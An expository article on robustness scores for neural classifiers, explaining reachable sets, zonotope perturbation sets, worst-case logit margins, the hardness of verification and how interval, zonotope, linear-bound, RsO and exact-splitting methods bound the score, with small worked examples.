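# Robustness scores from output reachable sets of neural classifiers

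## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and reachable sets

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. A robustness score measures how much room that choice has before some permitted change to the input would change it. The score is derived from the reachable set, the set of all outputs that the classifier produces on the permitted versions of the input. In *Reachable sets of classifiers and regression models* (2021; preprint 2020), Kopetzki and Günnemann defined the score under that name and gave methods for bounding it. Their work combines research on small input changes that fool neural networks with formal verification, which tries to prove that a program has some property on every input in a given set.

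### From an input to a class

A network's input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 features, one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The network transforms this list layer by layer. Each layer first applies a linear map, in which every output is the sum of the incoming numbers multiplied by fixed weights, plus a constant. (Strictly, the constant makes the map affine, but it is usually called linear.) Each hidden layer, meaning every layer before the last, then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), to each resulting number. This leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without ReLU, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear map.

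The last layer of a ReLU classifier has no ReLU. It outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the predicted class. Kopetzki and Günnemann work with the logits directly.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two logits, y₁ and y₂:

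z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂),  z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃,  y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (0.4, −0.6), the first linear map gives −0.2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1. The second hidden layer gives 3 and 2, and the logits are 3 and −8. The network predicts class 1, whose logit is 11 higher than the other.

A lead at one input is weak evidence about nearby inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found that a barely perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from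 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two panda pictures that look identical, only one of which the classifier labels correctly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green switches the classification from a red traffic light to a green one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks misclassify adversarially perturbed inputs with high confidence, and they attributed this mainly to the networks' linear character. If every feature moves by ε in the worst direction, a linear output moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With hundreds of features, the output can change a lot even though no single feature has changed much.

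An attacker's search can find adversarial examples, but failing to find any proves little, because even a tiny range of pixel values contains infinitely many images (or, on a computer, far too many to test). A claim about all of these images must start from a description of the whole set.

### Perturbation sets as zonotopes

The perturbation set is the set of changed versions of an input that an analyst considers possible. Kopetzki and Günnemann describe it with a zonotope, a shape that consists of a centre c and vectors g₁, …, gₘ, its generators:

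Z = { c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ : every βᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds a zonotope one generator at a time. The example starts with the centre (2, 3). The generator (1, 1) extends that point into the line segment from (1, 2) to (3, 4). A second generator, (0, 1), shifts every point of the segment up and down by at most one unit, which produces a parallelogram. In the plane, each further generator in a new direction adds another pair of parallel sides. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

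The centre of a perturbation set is the original input, and the generators encode what may change. Kopetzki and Günnemann use three shapes. In a *cube*, every feature can move independently by up to the same amount ε. Each feature has one generator, with ε in that feature's place and zeros elsewhere, so the matrix with the generators as columns is ε times the identity matrix. A *box* gives each feature its own limit, which puts ε₁, ε₂ and so on along the diagonal. This suits inputs with mixed units, such as an aircraft controller's distances in feet and angles in radians, where no single ε is sensible. The *free* shape allows any generators, so features can change together. For example, a generator with the same number in every entry can represent a uniform brightening of an image, which raises all pixels by the same amount.

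The difference between a cube and a free set is easy to overlook. Albarghouthi introduces a robustness property for images "slightly brighter or darker" than a given one, and formalises it by letting each pixel differ from the original by at most 0.1. This defines a cube, which for an MNIST digit has 784 generators and contains every pattern of speckle up to that strength as well as the uniform brightness changes. A free set with the single generator (0.1, …, 0.1) contains only the brightness changes. A classifier may well be robust on the free set and fail on the cube, so a robustness claim means little without a stated perturbation set.

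### The reachable set

The reachable set contains the classifier's outputs for every input in the perturbation set. Each output is a vector with one logit per class. The prediction is stable on the perturbation set if the originally predicted class has the highest logit in every output.

Half of the computation is easy. A linear map with weight matrix W and constant b sends the point c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ to

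(Wc + b) + β₁(Wg₁) + … + βₘ(Wgₘ),

which is again a point of a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁ to Wgₘ. The step is exact and costs a few matrix multiplications.

This no longer holds after a ReLU. In the small network from earlier, the first linear map turns a cube with ε = 0.2 around the input (0.4, −0.6) into a diamond with centre (−0.2, 1) and corners at (0.2, 1), (−0.2, 1.4), (−0.6, 1) and (−0.2, 0.6). The second coordinate is positive everywhere on the diamond, so ReLU doesn't change it. The first coordinate ranges from −0.6 to 0.2, so its neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. ReLU moves every point with a negative first coordinate horizontally onto the vertical axis. The right-hand tip of the diamond stays in place as a triangle with corners (0, 0.8), (0, 1.2) and (0.2, 1), while the rest flattens into a line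 segment from (0, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), which extends beyond the triangle at both ends.

That shape is not convex, because it contains the points (0.2, 1) and (0, 1.4) but not their midpoint (0.1, 1.2). Zonotopes are convex, so none can describe it exactly. In this example the two remaining ReLU neurons stay positive throughout, so the rest of the network maps the bent shape linearly into the space of logits.

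An unstable neuron gives two cases, one for each side of zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLU neurons can therefore split into as many as 2ⁿ cases. Their prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system had 300 such neurons each, so the worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their solver, also called Reluplex, postpones the splitting and skips much of it, and it proved several properties of those networks. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

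Such techniques help in practice, but there is strong reason to think that no method can be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input that satisfies given linear constraints to an output that satisfies other given linear constraints. Robustness questions have this form. The input constraints describe the perturbation set, and the output constraint requires another class's logit to be at least as large as the predicted class's. They argued that the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem efficiently in all cases, and an efficient algorithm for one would yield efficient algorithms for the rest.

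Their proof hides a logic puzzle inside a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses that each contain three true-or-false statements, and the task is to find an assignment that makes at least one statement in every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, so a single ReLU neuron can check a clause. Adding up the results gives the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold. Anyone who could always answer the question about the network quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

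Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and closed gaps in this proof. One gap was in the argument that a correct guess is easy to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input, but had not shown that it could be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which side of zero each ReLU neuron is on, which leaves a linear program that standard methods solve efficiently. The difficulty therefore lies in the ReLU choices, and the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

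Verification can remain hard even when a network has few input features. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear, and a brute-force method can check them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that brute force has essentially the best possible running time, provided that 3-SAT takes exponential time, as most complexity theorists assume. These are all worst-case results. A particular network may have few unstable neurons around a particular input and be easy to verify, but nobody can count on that for a large image classifier.

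In practice, analysts compute a simpler set in place of the exact one. An over-approximation contains the whole reachable set, and an under-approximation lies inside it. In the example, just after the first ReLU, the full triangle with corners (0, 0.6), (0, 1.4) and (0.2, 1) is an over-approximation of the bent shape, and it includes points such as (0.1, 1.2) that the network never produces. The smaller triangle on its own is an under-approximation that omits the two protruding ends of the line. An analyst may see dangers that do not exist when relying on an over-approximation, and may overlook real ones when relying on an under-approximation. Kopetzki and Günnemann compute both.

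### Certificates

Most work on verifying classifiers aims to produce a robustness certificate, a proof that the predicted class is the same on the whole perturbation set. An over-approximation of the reachable set can provide this proof. If the predicted class has the highest logit at every point of the over-approximation, it also does at every point of the reachable set, which lies inside it.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang classify verifiers as sound if they never certify an input that is not robust, and complete if they always reach a decision given enough time. Reluplex is both, but in the worst case it must handle the explosion of cases described above. Verifiers that rely on over-approximations are sound but incomplete, and they scale to larger networks. If such a verifier finds a point in the approximated output set where another class outscores the predicted one, the result is inconclusive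 because the point may not be one the network can produce.

Certification therefore has two possible results, "yes" or "not proved", although a complete verifier can replace the second with an actual adversarial example. Neither result measures how far ahead the predicted class stays. In the small network, the input (0.4, −0.6) is certified because class 1 stays ahead on the entire cube. Its lead shrinks from 11 at the original input to 6.6 at the worst permitted one, (0.2, −0.4), but the certificate would have been the same if the lead had shrunk to 0.01. With ten classes, the certificate also does not identify which of the nine rivals came closest. A robustness score gives both the size of the lead and the class against which it is measured.

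## The score as a worst-case margin

The margin at a single input is the predicted class's logit minus a rival's. The robustness score is the smallest margin anywhere in the reachable set. Let a be the class that the classifier predicts for the original input, b a rival class, and y_a and y_b their logits. Kopetzki and Günnemann define the score against b as

s_b = minimum of (y_a − y_b) over all outputs y in the reachable set.

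With ten classes, an input has nine such scores, and the lowest is the overall score. The small network from earlier has only one rival class, and its score on the cube with ε = 0.2 is 6.6.

If s_b is positive, class a has a higher logit than b on the whole perturbation set. If it is zero, b's logit equals a's somewhere but never exceeds it. If it is negative, b's logit exceeds a's on at least one permitted input, so the prediction is not stable. Kopetzki and Günnemann add that the classifier then assigns at least one permitted input to b, but this isn't true of every rival. Suppose that, at the output where a's margin over b is smallest, the logits are 1 for a, 1.5 for b and 2 for some third class. The score against b is negative, but the classifier predicts the third class there and may never predict b. The claim holds for the rival with the lowest negative score. No other class can have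 a higher logit at the output that gives this score, because that class would then have an even lower score.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that a continuous classifier predicts one class throughout the perturbation set exactly when that class's smallest lead over each rival is positive. An analyst can therefore use nine scores, instead of a complicated ten-dimensional set, to determine whether a ten-class classifier's prediction is stable.

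### The formula for a zonotope

A zonotope contains infinitely many points, but finding its smallest margin takes only a short sum. Every point has the form c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ. Write c_a for class a's entry in the centre and g_i,a for its entry in the i-th generator. Subtracting b's logit from a's gives

y_a − y_b = (c_a − c_b) + β₁(g_1,a − g_1,b) + … + βₘ(g_m,a − g_m,b).

The coefficients vary independently between −1 and 1, so each term has its own minimum. If the bracket is positive, the minimum is at βᵢ = −1, and if it is negative, at βᵢ = 1. Either way the term subtracts the bracket's absolute value, and

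s_b = c_a − c_b − Σ_i |g_i,a − g_i,b|.

*From Points to Sets* (2026) gives the general rule that a linear function w·y + d has the exact minimum w·c + d − Σ_i |w·g_i| on a zonotope. The score is the special case where d is zero and w has a 1 in position a, a −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. Computing it takes one subtraction and one addition per generator for each rival, with no search.

For example, take a network with three classes and suppose that no neuron is unstable on the perturbation set. The network is then linear there, and its reachable set is a single zonotope centred on the output for the original input. Let the centre be (3, 1.5, 0.5) and the generators (0.5, 0.4, −0.2) and (0.3, −0.5, 0.1). The classifier predicts class 1, and the scores are

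s₂ = (3 − 1.5) − |0.5 − 0.4| − |0.3 + 0.5| = 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.6

s₃ = (3 − 0.5) − |0.5 + 0.2| − |0.3 − 0.1| = 2.5 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.6

The overall score is 0.6, so the prediction is stable and class 2 is the closer rival. Both minima occur here at the same output, (2.2, 1.6, 0.6), where both coefficients are −1, but in general each rival has its own worst output.

When neurons are unstable, Kopetzki and Günnemann describe the outputs with a collection of zonotopes. The smallest margin on a union of sets is the smallest of the separate minima, so they apply the formula to each zonotope and keep the lowest result. Suppose the reachable set also included a second zonotope with centre (2.6, 0.7, 1) and the single generator (0.2, −0.1, −0.2), which touches the first at a corner. Its own scores would be 1.6 against class 2 and 1.2 against class 3. The union would then score 0.6 against class 2,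 from the first zonotope, and 1.2 against class 3, from the second.

### Why the logits need a joint bound

A simpler method would bound each logit separately and compare the extremes. In the three-class example (with the first zonotope alone), class 1's logit lies between 2.2 and 3.8, class 2's between 0.6 and 2.4, and class 3's between 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting each rival's highest value from class 1's lowest gives −0.2 for class 2 and 1.4 for class 3. This method can therefore prove that class 1's logit stays above class 3's but not that it stays above class 2's, even though it is always at least 0.6 higher than class 2's.

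The separate bounds combine values that never occur together. Class 1's logit is 2.2 only when both coefficients are −1, and class 2's logit is then 1.6. Class 2's logit reaches 2.4 only when β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, and class 1's logit is then 3.2. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the "shadow" of a higher-dimensional hypercube. Each point in the hypercube is one combination of coefficients, and it projects to a single point in the zonotope, which gives the values of all the logits.

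For each generator, the separate bounds subtract |g_i,a| + |g_i,b|, while the joint bound subtracts |g_i,a − g_i,b|. These amounts are equal if the entries have opposite signs, but if the entries have the same sign, the separate bounds subtract too much, by twice the smaller absolute value. The generator (0.5, 0.4, −0.2) has the same sign for classes 1 and 2, so the separate bounds subtract 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 too much, which is the whole difference between 0.6 and −0.2. Separate bounds are loosest for perturbations that push two logits in the same direction, which are the least able to change the prediction.

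In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) use a method that tracks only a lowest and a highest value for every neuron. The method would normally end with separate bounds on the logits, but they fold the subtraction y_a − y_b into the last linear layer and bound the difference directly. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 1 and 3, with y_a = 2h and y_b = h. Separate bounds give a minimum difference of 2 − 3 = −1, but the difference equals h, so its true minimum is 1. Gowal and colleagues show that folding never gives a worse bound, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses it as a routine step.

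Folding repairs only the last layer, so earlier layers still lose the relations between neurons. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* attributes this loss to the order of two operations. Layer-by-layer intervals take the absolute values of each weight matrix and then multiply the matrices, whereas the tightest intervals come from multiplying first. For example, if a network copies a number into two neurons and later subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. Layer-by-layer intervals let the two copies vary independently, which gives a range twice as wide as the original one. Zonotopes keep the signs of their generators through every linear layer, so the copies cancel.

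### Non-convex reachable sets

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, say that the reachable set is hard to optimise over because it is non-convex, and they replace it with a larger convex set. This can lower the score, but only if the larger set extends beyond the convex hull of the reachable set, because the worst-case margin is the same over a set and its convex hull.

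The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points. The margin is a linear function of the logits, so its value at an average of several points is the same average of its values at those points. That average is never below the smallest of those values, so the smallest margin on the convex hull is the same as on the set itself.

The bent shape from the small network illustrates this. Its convex hull is the full triangle with corners (0, 0.6), (0, 1.4) and (0.2, 1). The remaining neurons are all active, so the margin at a point (z₁, z₂) is 2z₁ + 11z₂, which equals 6.6, 15.4 and 11.4 at the three corners. The minimum over the triangle is therefore the true score of 6.6, even though the triangle includes points outside the bent shape.

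The argument applies only to the final set, or to a set after which the rest of the network is linear. If more unstable ReLU neurons follow, replacing the set with its hull can lower the score. For example, ReLU maps the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) onto an L whose arms run from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the rest of the network computes the margin |z₁ − z₂| + |1 − z₁ − z₂| with four ReLU neurons, two for each absolute value. This margin is 1 everywhere on the L but 0 at (0.5, 0.5), which lies in the hull. Replacing the L with its hull would therefore reduce the score from 1 to 0.

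Verification is still hard. Finding the exact convex hull of the output reachable set is at least as hard as finding the scores, since the scores follow directly from the hull.

### Larger perturbation sets

The true score never rises when the perturbation set grows, because adding inputs can only add outputs to the reachable set, and a minimum over more outputs cannot be higher. With no perturbation, the score equals the ordinary margin. In the small network, the score for a cube around (0.4, −0.6) is 11 − 22ε for ε up to 0.5, so it falls from 11 with no perturbation to 8.8 at ε = 0.1 and 0 at ε = 0.5. It stays at 0 for larger ε because this network's first logit is never negative and its second is never positive, so the second can equal the first but never exceed it.

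Wong and Kolter use the same monotonicity to search for the largest ε at which their certificate still holds. This ε is a distance in input space, whereas the score is a margin between logits.

The comparison works only when one set contains the other. In their experiments, Kopetzki and Günnemann define a free set that brightens or darkens all features together by up to ε and also lets each feature vary by a small fixed amount δ. This set fits inside a cube of size ε + δ, so its score is at least as high as that cube's. It doesn't fit inside the cube of size ε, so either of those two scores can be higher. Their boxes have the same volume as the cubes of a given ε, so a box of a different shape extends further than the cube in some directions and less far in others. A higher score on the box therefore doesn't show that the classifier resists a larger set of changes.

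### What a unit of score means

The most serious objection to using the score as a measurement is that its unit seems arbitrary. If an engineer multiplies all the weights and constants of the last layer by 10, every logit and every score becomes ten times as large. The order of the logits stays the same, so no prediction changes on any input. The three-class example would have scores of 6 and 16 instead of 0.6 and 1.6, with the classifier no more robust than before. (Adding the same number to all the logits is harmless, because it cancels in the subtraction.)

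Kopetzki and Günnemann use the scores to compare reachable sets and take a higher score to mean greater robustness. Despite the objection, this largely holds within one network, where all scores share a scale, so the finding that class 2 comes closer than class 3 is meaningful. Between two networks, a difference in raw scores may reflect only the size of the last layer's weights.

When the classifier converts its logits into probabilities with softmax, the margin is the logarithm of the odds of a against b, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. A score of 0.6 means that these odds never fall below e^0.6, or about 1.8 to 1, compared with e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, at the original input. The odds of a against class 3 are about 12 to 1 at the original input and never fall below about 5 to 1.

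All the scores together also bound the predicted class's probability, which is never below

1 / (1 + Σ_b e^(−s_b)).

In the example, the bound is about 57%, compared with 77% at the original input. With many classes, the bound can be much weaker than one would expect from any single score. If all nine rivals in a ten-class problem have a score of 0.6, the bound is only about 17%, even though the prediction is provably stable.

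Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, interpret worst-case margins as probabilities when they choose training targets. They take a margin of log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, to mean a worst-case probability of 90%, and log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, to mean 60%. These figures are exact for two classes. One of their datasets has seven, and if the worst-case margins over all six other classes were exactly 2.2, the bound on the probability would be 60% instead of 90%.

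Reading the score as log-odds explains its unit, but the score still depends on the scale. After the multiplication by 10, the softmax probabilities are different, and the worst-case odds against class 2 are about 403 to 1. This difference matters if someone relies on those probabilities. Zügner and Günnemann warn that deep networks tend to be overconfident and give one class a probability of almost 1. The worst-case log-odds describes the network's own probabilities, which may be a poor guide to how often the network is right.

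Dividing each score by the margin at the original input removes the effect of any constant that multiplies the last layer. In the example, this gives 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 against class 2 and 1.6/2.5 = 0.64 against class 3. Each result is the fraction of the original margin that remains after the worst permitted change. Because the original margin is positive, the division changes neither the sign nor the verdict on stability. When neurons are unstable, the original margin has to be computed by running the network on the original input, since the centres of the computed zonotopes may differ from the network's output at that input.

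The division can make a small lead look safe. Suppose another rival starts only 0.1 behind and the worst case reduces this to 0.09. Its normalised score is 0.9, the best of the three, although a slightly larger perturbation set might be enough to let it overtake. The ratio shows how much of a lead the perturbations erode but not how small the lead was to begin with, so it is best reported alongside the raw score.

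The scale of the logits also causes problems for attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a standard attack that repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. On one model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the logits were so large that nearly all the computed directions were zero, and the attack made no progress. Dividing the logits by a constant left every prediction unchanged and showed the model's weakness much more accurately.

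Their remedy was to use a new quantity in the attack. Apart from its sign, it is the true class's margin over the strongest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-class example, it is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 at the centre and 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 at the worst output. Multiplying all the logits by 10 changes neither number. In tests on 43 models, the plain margin did up to 21% worse than this ratio on individual models and never more than 5% better, though the averages were close. The ratio suits an attack, which evaluates one point at a time. It is less convenient as a score because its denominator varies across the reachable set, so the zonotope formula no longer applies. Dividing by the original margin leaves the formula intact because that margin is a constant.

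### Earlier forms of the score

The term "robustness score" was introduced in 2020 for an existing quantity. Wong and Kolter had already used a linear programme, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, to find the smallest value of the true class's logit minus a rival's. Their constraints describe a convex set that contains the reachable set, so if the minimum is positive for every rival, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the input. Solving a linear programme for every input and every rival would take too long, so they compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum with a single backward pass through a modified network.

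Zügner and Günnemann named the minimum the "worst case margin" and applied it to graphs. Their networks classify nodes, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each node has features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a word occurs. The prediction for a node also depends on its neighbours, so an attacker may flip features on several nodes, up to a limit for each node and a limit on the total. The margin is still the minimum of one logit minus another over every output the network can produce, although the perturbation set is now a finite collection of tables of zeros and ones instead of a zonotope. A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), uses the worst-case margin for changes to the links.

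Günnemann co-wrote both the 2019 paper on graph networks and the 2020 work on reachable sets. Kopetzki and Günnemann added a way to compute the quantity on unions of zonotopes, from outside and inside the reachable set, and the use of the number itself to compare inputs and rival classes.

The worst-case margin is still used, sometimes with the opposite sign. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki et al., 2026) defines it as the largest value of the rival class's logit minus the true class's logit, so negative values indicate robustness. A score of 0.6 would be −0.6 under that definition.

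### Predicted class and true class

Many of these definitions start from the true class, while Kopetzki and Günnemann start from the class the classifier predicts. The two versions agree on correctly classified inputs but can differ sharply on misclassified ones. Suppose the correct answer in the three-class example is class 2. The score is still 0.6, because class 1 has the largest logit throughout. The smallest value of class 2's logit minus class 1's is −2.4, and the difference would be negative even without perturbation.

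The score therefore measures how stable a prediction is, not whether it is correct. An extreme case is a network whose last layer ignores its input and always outputs a logit of 5 for class 1 and 0 for the others. Its overall score is 5 on every perturbation set, but it misclassifies 90% of a test set with ten equally common classes. Kopetzki and Günnemann acknowledge that a wrong prediction can in theory have a high score. For such an input, a high score means that no permitted perturbation will correct the prediction.

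The true-class version combines accuracy and stability in one number, but it needs a label. New inputs have no label, so the score has to use the predicted class instead. Wong and Kolter also use the predicted class when they check unlabelled inputs for possible tampering. If the certificate holds, the network assigns the same class to every input within the permitted distance. Tampering within that distance therefore cannot have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, although the network may be wrong about both the original and the altered input.

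## Enclosing the reachable set to bound the score from below

The smallest margin on an over-approximation of the reachable set is never above the true score, so a positive one proves that the prediction is stable. How far the computed score falls short depends mostly on how a method treats unstable neurons. A network with two inputs and two unstable neurons is enough to separate the main methods:

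h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y_a = 2.5,  y_b = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂)

The original input is (0, 0), where the logits are 2.5 and 0. The perturbation set is the cube with ε = 1, so both inputs range from −1 to 1. If h₁ and h₂ are both positive, y_b equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y_b equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y_b is 0. The true score is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

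### Intervals

The layer-by-layer intervals of Gowal and colleagues bound both h₁ and h₂ between −2 and 2, so their ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2 and y_b lies between 0 and 4. The resulting score is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

The error arises because h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, whereas h₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = −1, and intervals cannot record this conflict. They are, however, fast to compute. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) describe a verifier that combines many of the methods in this section. They say intervals need about two ordinary operations for each operation in the network, one for each end of the interval.

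### A single zonotope

A zonotope does represent the conflict. The first layer maps the input square to a diamond with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose corners lie on the axes at distance 2 from the centre. The ReLU step is difficult because its result has to be a zonotope again.

The standard solution, from a verifier called DeepZ, encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a parallelogram. Suppose the neuron's input h ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u. The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope λ = u/(u − l) and never falls below the ReLU. The gap between them is widest at h = 0, where it is μ = −lu/(u − l). A parallel line that is lower by μ passes through the origin and never rises above the ReLU. The output therefore lies between the two lines, which gives

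ReLU(h) = λh + μ/2 + (μ/2)β_new, for some β_new between −1 and 1.

In the zonotope, this means multiplying the neuron's entries in the centre and the generators by λ, adding μ/2 to its entry in the centre, and appending a generator with μ/2 in the neuron's place and zeros elsewhere. Stable neurons need no new generator, since ReLU either leaves their values unchanged or sets them to zero.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1. Adding the two outputs gives

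y_b = x₁ + 1 + ½β₃ + ½β₄.

The input x₂ has cancelled, as it should, but the highest value is still 3, so the score is −0.5. The remaining error comes from the new coefficients β₃ and β₄, which vary freely regardless of the input. For instance, at the input (1, 0), both ReLU neurons output 1, but the parallelograms allow each to output 1.5.

A linear layer takes more computation as the number of generators grows, and a deep network can add thousands of them. PyRAT, by Lemesle and colleagues, can merge generators when there are too many, which enlarges the set but keeps the result sound.

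### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, also place each unstable ReLU between two lines, but the lines need not be parallel. The upper line is the same as before. The lower line can be αh for any α between 0 and 1. The method then works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU output with whichever line gives a safe lower bound. In the example, both outputs enter the margin with a minus sign, so both need the upper line ½h + 1:

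y_a − y_b ≥ 2.5 − (½h₁ + 1) − (½h₂ + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

In a deeper network, the replacement continues layer by layer until only the inputs are left. Wong and Kolter's backward pass works this way. *Out of the Shadows* mentions that some newer tools also tune the parameters of the bounds by gradient steps. Adjusting α can't help here, because the calculation doesn't use the lower lines.

Even the tightest convex enclosure of each ReLU on its own would give −0.5. This enclosure, the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU graph, still allows an output of 1.5 from both neurons at the input (1, 0). PyRAT's constrained zonotopes, which require every ReLU output to be at least 0 and at least its input, have the same limit. A method must consider the two neurons together or treat their positive and negative cases separately to do better.

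### RsO

RsO, the over-approximation method in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, divides the space before each ReLU step into quadrants where every unstable neuron has a fixed sign. ReLU is linear within a quadrant, but the part of a zonotope that lies in one quadrant is usually not a zonotope. In the example it is a triangle, which cannot be a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry. RsO therefore encloses each part in a shrunken copy of the original zonotope and then sets the negative coordinates of that copy to zero.

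To decide how far to shrink a generator, RsO computes which values of its coefficient still allow a point in the quadrant when all the other generators contribute as much as possible towards reaching it. Kopetzki and Günnemann illustrate this using a zonotope with centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). The first coordinate of its points is always positive. The second, 1 + 3β₂ + 0.5β₃, ranges from −2.5 to 4.5, so the zonotope extends into two quadrants.

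In the upper quadrant, the second coordinate must be at least 0. Even with β₃ = 1, this requires β₂ ≥ −0.5, so β₂ has only three quarters of its range. RsO therefore multiplies the second generator by 0.75 and moves the centre to (6.5, 1.75). In the lower quadrant, β₂ can be at most −1/6, so the factor is 5/12. Setting the second coordinate to zero then leaves a line segment from (1, 0) to about (8.67, 0). Without shrinking, the segment would extend to (11, 0), although the first coordinate reaches 11 only where the second is positive.

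In general, for generator j and a coordinate d that has to be non-negative, RsO computes

t = c_d + Σ_i |g_i,d| − 2|g_j,d|,

the highest value the coordinate can reach when generator j lowers it as much as possible. If t is negative, the factor is 1 − |t|/(2|g_j,d|), and otherwise it is 1. Coordinates that have to be negative have a mirrored formula, and the smallest factor over all coordinates applies.

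In the two-input network, t = 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 throughout, so all four pieces start as the whole diamond. RsO leaves the first unchanged, flattens two others onto the axes as segments from −2 to 2, and reduces the last to the point (0, 0). On each piece, y_b is at most 2, so the score is 0.5, which is the true value. The improvement comes entirely from separating the sign combinations.

The pieces also contain points that ReLU can never output, such as (−2, 0), because RsO shrinks the zonotope without cutting it off at zero. These points don't worsen the bound here, but they do if the two logits are swapped, so that y_a = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) and y_b = −0.5. The sum of two ReLU outputs is never negative, so the true score is again 0.5, and this time intervals give exactly that. A single zonotope gives −0.5. RsO gives the worst bound, −1.5, because its pieces include points where y_a is −2.

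Kopetzki and Günnemann state that their sets always lie inside those of an earlier zonotope method, AI2. The swapped network shows that they don't always lie inside DeepZ's. By default, PyRAT runs interval analysis alongside its other methods and intersects the results. Doing the same here would remove the negative outputs with little extra computation.

### Exact splitting

Exact methods cut the set at zero and keep both parts. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) processes the neurons of a layer one after another. In the example, the first neuron cuts the diamond into a left and a right triangle and flattens the left one onto the vertical axis. The second neuron cuts both results again. This leaves four pieces: a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), two of its edges, and one of its corners. The highest value of y_b on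 the triangle is 2, so the score is exactly 0.5.

Triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives need a more general description than a zonotope. A *star set* also has a centre and generators, but its coefficients can satisfy any linear constraints, so each cut adds a constraint. Checking whether a neuron is unstable then takes a linear programme. The *face lattice* that Yang and colleagues use lists all the corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces of a set, and which faces contain which. A linear layer changes only the positions of the corners, and a neuron is unstable if its value is positive at one corner and negative at another, so this check needs no linear programme. However, the list can be very long. A cube with d features has 2^d corners and 3^d faces of all dimensions, so this description suits perturbations of a few pixels better than those of a whole image.

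| Method | Score, original network | Score, swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Single zonotope | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 0.5 (with α = 0) |
| RsO, four pieces | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Exact splitting | 0.5 | 0.5 |

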